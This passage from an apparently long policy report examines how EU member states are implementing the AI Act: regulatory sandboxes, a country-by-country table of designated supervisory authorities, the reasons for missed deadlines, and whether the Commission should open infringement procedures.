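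While the start-up takes part in the sandbox, authorities may not fine it for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. They also may not fine it under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

Article 57's protection from fines does not cover liability for damage. An applicant who suffers a loss because of the software can still sue, and in Italy may now benefit from the presumption about causation. Article 57 also mentions only administrative fines, so it would not by itself stop a prosecution under Italy's new Article 437-bis.

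The sandbox's protection from fines matters less for now, because the high-risk rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2027 and the start-up faces few other fines under the AI Act. Until then, the guidance is the stronger reason to join. The exit report may also help the start-up later with a certifier or a customer.

### Spain's pilot and Lithuania's

Spain created the EU's first AI sandbox by Royal Decree 817/2023 of 8 November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Participants tested their systems against requirements taken from the draft regulation. In April 2025 the government admitted 12 high-risk systems, from fields including biometrics, employment and medical diagnostics. The decree had a maximum term of 36 months, which ran out in November 2026.

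The main public result of the Spanish sandbox is a set of 16 guides that AESIA published in December 2025, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. The guides are useful to companies that did not take part, but they are not evidence that participants reached the market sooner or built safer products. The sandbox's twelve systems would be too few to show either with much confidence.

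Lithuania, where the Innovation Agency is also the notifying authority, had AI sandbox pilots under way by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

At least two states, Spain and Lithuania, have run a regulatory sandbox specifically for AI Act compliance, both as pilots. The count is higher if it includes data protection authorities, such as those of France and Denmark, that have advised selected AI projects on privacy law in what they call sandboxes. But these schemes do not by themselves meet Article 57, which requires supervision under the AI Act. Most states therefore still have to open a sandbox before the postponed deadline of August 2027.

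### Germany's and Italy's plans

The KI-MIG requires the Bundesnetzagentur to set up and run at least one sandbox, and lets other competent authorities open their own. It sets no opening date. The digital ministry can set the details by ordinance without the Bundesrat's consent, or delegate that power to the Bundesnetzagentur.

The AI Act gives small firms and start-ups priority access to sandboxes. Germany goes beyond this minimum by extending priority to universities, research institutes and their spin-offs if their work helps bring AI systems to market. The agency must also involve the responsible data protection authority, which assesses whether a project may reuse personal data collected for another purpose. This should make it easier for participants to be shielded from data protection fines as well, provided that the authority guides them and does not merely check their files.

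Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox, but they then do not get the sandbox's protection from fines. In Germany they submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority, and the test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The AI Act allows this tacit approval only where national law provides for it, as Germany's KI-MIG does. Elsewhere companies have to wait for an authorisation. The German rule spares companies a long wait, but an understaffed authority could approve a risky test by failing to read the plan in time.

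In Italy, AgID and ACN must set up and jointly manage the sandboxes, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Italy*. They consult the defence ministry on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry on systems for the courts. The July draft of the decree has six articles on an "Italian experimentation space for AI" and allows ACN to inspect real-world tests without notice. In Germany, a company can begin a test if its regulator does not respond.

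## Who missed the deadline and what the Commission did

Only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), which surveyed laws, drafts and announcements in all 27 member states. At least ten states have now designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. At the latest full count, in June 2026, most of the others had a bill or a proposal, and six had not designated anyone.

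### The position in each state

The table combines Pinto's findings with the Future of Life Institute's tracker, last updated on 17 June 2026. It adds Germany, whose law took effect six weeks after that update. Dates show when the national law took effect, unless the table gives another event. "Pending" means pending as of 17 June, and some of these states, most likely Poland, may have acted since.

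| State | Both authorities designated? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Pending | None designated; an AI service desk at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator may take the role |
| Belgium | Pending | None designated; the coalition agreement points to the postal and telecoms regulator |
| Bulgaria | Pending | None designated |
| Croatia | Pending | None designated |
| Cyprus | Announced before the deadline | No published law at that point |
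| Czech Republic | Pending | Bill names the telecoms office |
| Denmark | By the deadline | Law 467, in force 2 August 2025 |
| Estonia | Pending | None designated |
| Finland | Later: 1 January 2026 | Law 1377/2025 |
| France | Pending | Bill |
| Germany | Later: 29 July 2026 | KI-MIG |
| Greece | Pending | None designated; draft law expected in June 2026 |
| Hungary | Later: second half of 2025 | Government Decree 344/2025 |
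| Ireland | Later: announced 16 September 2025 | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 |
| Italy | Later: 10 October 2025 | Law 132/2025 |
| Latvia | Pending | A ministry report recommends 12 to 14 market surveillance authorities |
| Lithuania | By the deadline | Communications regulator and Innovation Agency |
| Luxembourg | Pending | Bill introduced in December 2024 |
| Malta | Later: by June 2026 | Two authorities had announced their roles by July 2025, without a public legal act |
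| Netherlands | Pending | Draft law of April 2026 |
| Poland | Pending | Lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026 |
| Portugal | Pending | Government chose the telecoms regulator in September 2025, but no notifying authority |
| Romania | Pending | Government memorandum of March 2026 |
| Slovakia | Pending | Draft law |
| Slovenia | Later: November 2025 | National law |
| Spain | Pending | AESIA is in place; the notifying authority exists only in the draft law |
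| Sweden | Pending | Government proposal names the post and telecoms authority |

Denmark met the deadline but had not finished designating supervisors for the transparency duties when they began on 2 August 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the responsible ministry said four days later that it was still working on this. A bill on Danish supervision had lapsed because of the general election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 law gave its authorities only part of the AI Act to enforce. If so, the table lists Denmark as complete even though no Danish authority can yet act on an unlabelled deepfake.

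### How the count moved, and why counts differ

One week before the deadline, 21 states had not put an implementing bill before parliament and 13 had not announced their authorities. By mid-September 2025, the Commission's public list of single points of contact had seven entries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*). Marcelin counted eight in March 2026, with Italy the only addition.

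On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute rated nine states as complete, twelve as partly complete and six as having made no designations. Germany's law has since moved it from partly complete to complete, so the counts are now ten, eleven and six if nothing else has changed.

The two lists have similar totals but differ on several countries. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still had no contact points for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the tracker rates as complete, but it had them for Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, which the tracker rates as partial. It marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain with an asterisk because the national decision was still awaiting final adoption, although Slovenia's law had been in force since November.

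Part of the difference is due to delays in paperwork. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found that some authorities named in national laws did not yet appear on the Commission's sites, and attributed this to the time formal notification takes.

The remaining differences between sources come from how they define a designated authority. A government can announce an authority, name it in a draft law or designate it in a law that has taken effect, but the authority gets its powers only from a law in effect. The tracker run by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separates official designations from those that exist only in drafts or announcements. Cabas Arráiz's database of 1 September 2026 uses a looser definition. It lists 72 bodies in 30 European countries and assigns a model of supervision to nearly every country, including Austria, Belgium and Estonia,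 none of which had designated an authority by June.

Governments also stand to benefit from the more generous counts. Six weeks after the deadline, *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025), from the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, described Ireland as one of the first six states to designate its authorities.

The law firm CMS gives a much larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It wrote that all member states had to notify their authorities to the Commission and that "they complied". But the 2,000 appear to be the bodies that already check products under other EU laws, in 38 categories that include cosmetics, crystal glass and tobacco. One of the firm's examples is the Greek recycling agency, though Greece had not designated any authority under the AI Act by June 2026.

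Many of these bodies will supervise AI in the products they already check. They do not cover hiring software, banned practices or chatbots, and a state that has them may still lack a notifying authority or a single point of contact. The figure of 2,000 is therefore a reason for concern about how many bodies may end up interpreting the Act, but it is poor evidence that states met their deadline.

### Why so many states were late

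Pinto attributes the delays to three causes, with an example of each. In France, ministries and regulators spent months settling who would get which powers. Luxembourg's government had introduced its bill in good time, but parliament was still examining it when the deadline passed. In Germany, an early election slowed the work.

Elections continued to disrupt legislation, as when the Danish bill lapsed. In Romania, the problem was instead the AI bill before parliament in July 2025, which named no authorities, took no account of the AI Act, and received mostly negative official opinions.

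The type of legal act also seems to have mattered. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary a government decree, so neither had to wait for a full act of parliament. Germany had to pass a law through both chambers, and it took effect almost a year late. Having many authorities was apparently less of an obstacle, because Ireland and Finland both chose a distributed system and were among the earlier states to finish.

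Some governments may also have been waiting for the AI Act to change. In September 2025, 31 civil society organisations wrote that governments were hesitating because pressure to "stop the clock" on the Act made them fear their work would be wasted. In the letter, hosted by the signatory epicenter.works, the organisations described a vicious cycle in which the states' delays strengthened the case for postponing the Act.

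The AI Omnibus accounts for only some of the delay. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, when most states were already late, so it cannot explain why 21 of them had no bill before parliament in July 2025. It is a better explanation for the slow progress that followed. Governments drafting laws in early 2026 did not know which systems the AI Office would take over or when the high-risk rules would start, and these questions were not settled until July 2026.

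Italy also missed an earlier AI Act deadline. It had to identify its Article 77 fundamental rights bodies by 2 November 2024, which required no new agency, but it had still not done so nine months later, on 2 August 2025.

### What a missing authority means in practice

Neither Greece nor Belgium had designated an authority by June 2026, but employers in both countries still may not use software that infers their staff's emotions, and companies must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

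Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the Commission describes complaints from individuals as essential to enforcement. In a country without such an authority, people have nowhere to send these complaints. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the news agency Ritzau that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain, B.T. reported.

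Other laws fill some of the gap. The Greek employee could complain to the data protection authority, since the software processes personal data, or sue. But a data protection authority without powers under the AI Act would have to find a breach of data protection law. That may be straightforward for emotion recognition at work but much harder for a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is an AI.

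The lack of a national authority also disadvantages companies. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year, so they should be able to expect an authority that can advise them on the rules. Without one, a firm that is unsure whether its system counts as emotion recognition has to rely on the Commission's guidelines and its own lawyers. In August 2025, consumer groups and regulators in Germany called on the government to appoint an authority (Kroet, 2025).

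A missing penalty law has a narrower effect. An authority may be able to order a company to stop but have no legal basis for a fine. A later penalty law normally can't be applied to conduct that ended before it took effect, so that conduct goes unpunished. For a year, Italy had authorities but no rules on fines.

A missing notifying authority mainly affects companies that certify AI systems. These companies apply for approval in the state where they are established, so they cannot apply if that state has no authority to receive applications. Only some high-risk systems need an outside certifier, mainly certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices, and the high-risk rules for them do not apply yet. The gap does little harm today, but certifiers need approval well before their customers need certificates.

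A company based in a state without a market surveillance authority can still face enforcement in other states where it sells. German authorities, for example, can restrict an Austrian company's product sold in Germany. They must then inform the Commission and the other member states, whose authorities can object, but Austria would have no market surveillance authority to do so.

The letter from the 31 organisations overstates its case by describing the rules for general-purpose models as unenforceable without national authorities, since the Commission alone enforces those rules. Its argument about the bans was sound, and became more pressing once national enforcement powers began to apply.

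### What the Commission did

The Commission first sent the member states a gentle reminder. Roberto Viola signed the letter on 25 June 2025, and his department sent it the next morning under the subject line "Courtesy reminder about upcoming obligations under the AI Act". He offered help and named two officials for questions. In the annex, the Commission asked late governments for a progress report with an expected adoption date, and asked whether anything in the country's politics might affect that date. It did not mention legal action.

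In late July, *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was urging governments to speed up. It had given them a detailed template for judging whether their authorities had adequate resources.

When the governance rules began to apply in August, the European Commission said it was considering the notifications and would publish a list "in due time". By mid-September it had published the first seven contact points. The web page with the list also contains the Commission's only clear public threat, that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against a state that has not designated a market surveillance authority. Journalists in the late states noticed the risk, and ECO's *Portugal is not alone* said that Portugal could face proceedings.

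The Commission starts an infringement procedure by sending the state a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply. If the Commission is not satisfied with the reply, it can issue a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and a further deadline. After that, it can take the state to the Court of Justice.

By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened an infringement procedure against any member state for failing to designate its AI Act authorities. This finding is provisional because it rests on the absence of reported cases. The Commission's regular announcements cover only what it considers key decisions, so its public infringement register, which holds the full record, could contain a case that attracted no attention.

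In the meantime the Commission has relied on cooperation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, governments compared their experience with market surveillance, sandboxes and the bans.

### How it treated other missed deadlines

The closest precedent is the EU's Deforestation Regulation, which is meant to keep goods linked to forest clearance off the EU market. Like the AI Act, it applies directly but needs each state to designate authorities. States had until 30 December 2023 to do so. Almost three years later, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (19 November 2026).

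If the Commission moved at the pace it did over the Deforestation Regulation, it would send the first letters over the AI Act in June 2028, more than six months after the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring begin. The comparison is imperfect because the EU had also postponed the Deforestation Regulation's main duties, which made the lack of authorities less urgent.

Bulgaria had designated authorities for every product the regulation covers except rubber, but the Commission still sent it a letter. By that standard, a partial designation under the AI Act would not protect Spain, which lacks a notifying authority. The Commission also treated failure to notify it of designated authorities as a breach, so a state with working authorities could be at risk if it has not sent the Commission their details. Bulgaria and Greece are among the six states that had designated no authorities under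 the AI Act in June.

The Commission can act much faster. Spain missed a deadline of 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act deadline, to submit a report on its protected habitats. According to the European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026), the Commission sent Spain a letter of formal notice on 30 January 2026 and a reasoned opinion on 8 July. Proving that a country has not designated an authority under the AI Act should be about as easy as proving that it has not submitted a report.

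The Commission also acts quickly on directives. On 25 September 2026 it sent letters to 18 states that had not notified full transposition of new electricity rules. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) covers this deadline and several other recent ones. The EU treaties give the Commission more leverage over directives. If a state fails to notify its measures for transposing a directive, the Court can impose a financial penalty in its first judgment. With a regulation such as the AI Act, the Commission normally has to win one case and then, if the state still does not comply, bring another to obtain a penalty.

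### Firmness or patience

In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), dated 23 September, the 31 organisations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and to the heads of state and government. They wanted the Commission to use its powers at once, press states to pass their laws and fund their authorities, and leave the Act unchanged. They also accused the Commission of becoming a roadblock to national implementation, and asked the states to legislate before the end of 2025.

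Neither side did what they asked. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus two months later, and most states ended the year without a law.

Members of the European Parliament have also criticised the Commission's enforcement, but they have focused mainly on the most powerful AI models and paid less attention, at least in public, to the missing national authorities. After a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November 2026 two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter demanding full enforcement of the rules for frontier models.

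The Commission had good reasons to be patient at first. Most late governments were working on a law, and a procedure against more than 20 states at once would have taken up staff in Brussels and in the ministries writing the bills. Haste could also have produced weak authorities, when the Act requires independent ones with enough expertise. And while the Omnibus was under negotiation, the Commission would have been suing states for not implementing rules it was proposing to change.

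Most of these reasons have been weak since July 2026. The amended text is final, the duty to designate authorities was never postponed, and companies and citizens now have rules that someone should be enforcing. A letter of formal notice is also a modest step. It gives a government two months to explain itself, which is easy to do if its bill is close to adoption. The case for sending one is strongest for any of the six states that had no designated authority in June and still have none, and weaker for a state such as Poland, where parliament was already voting.
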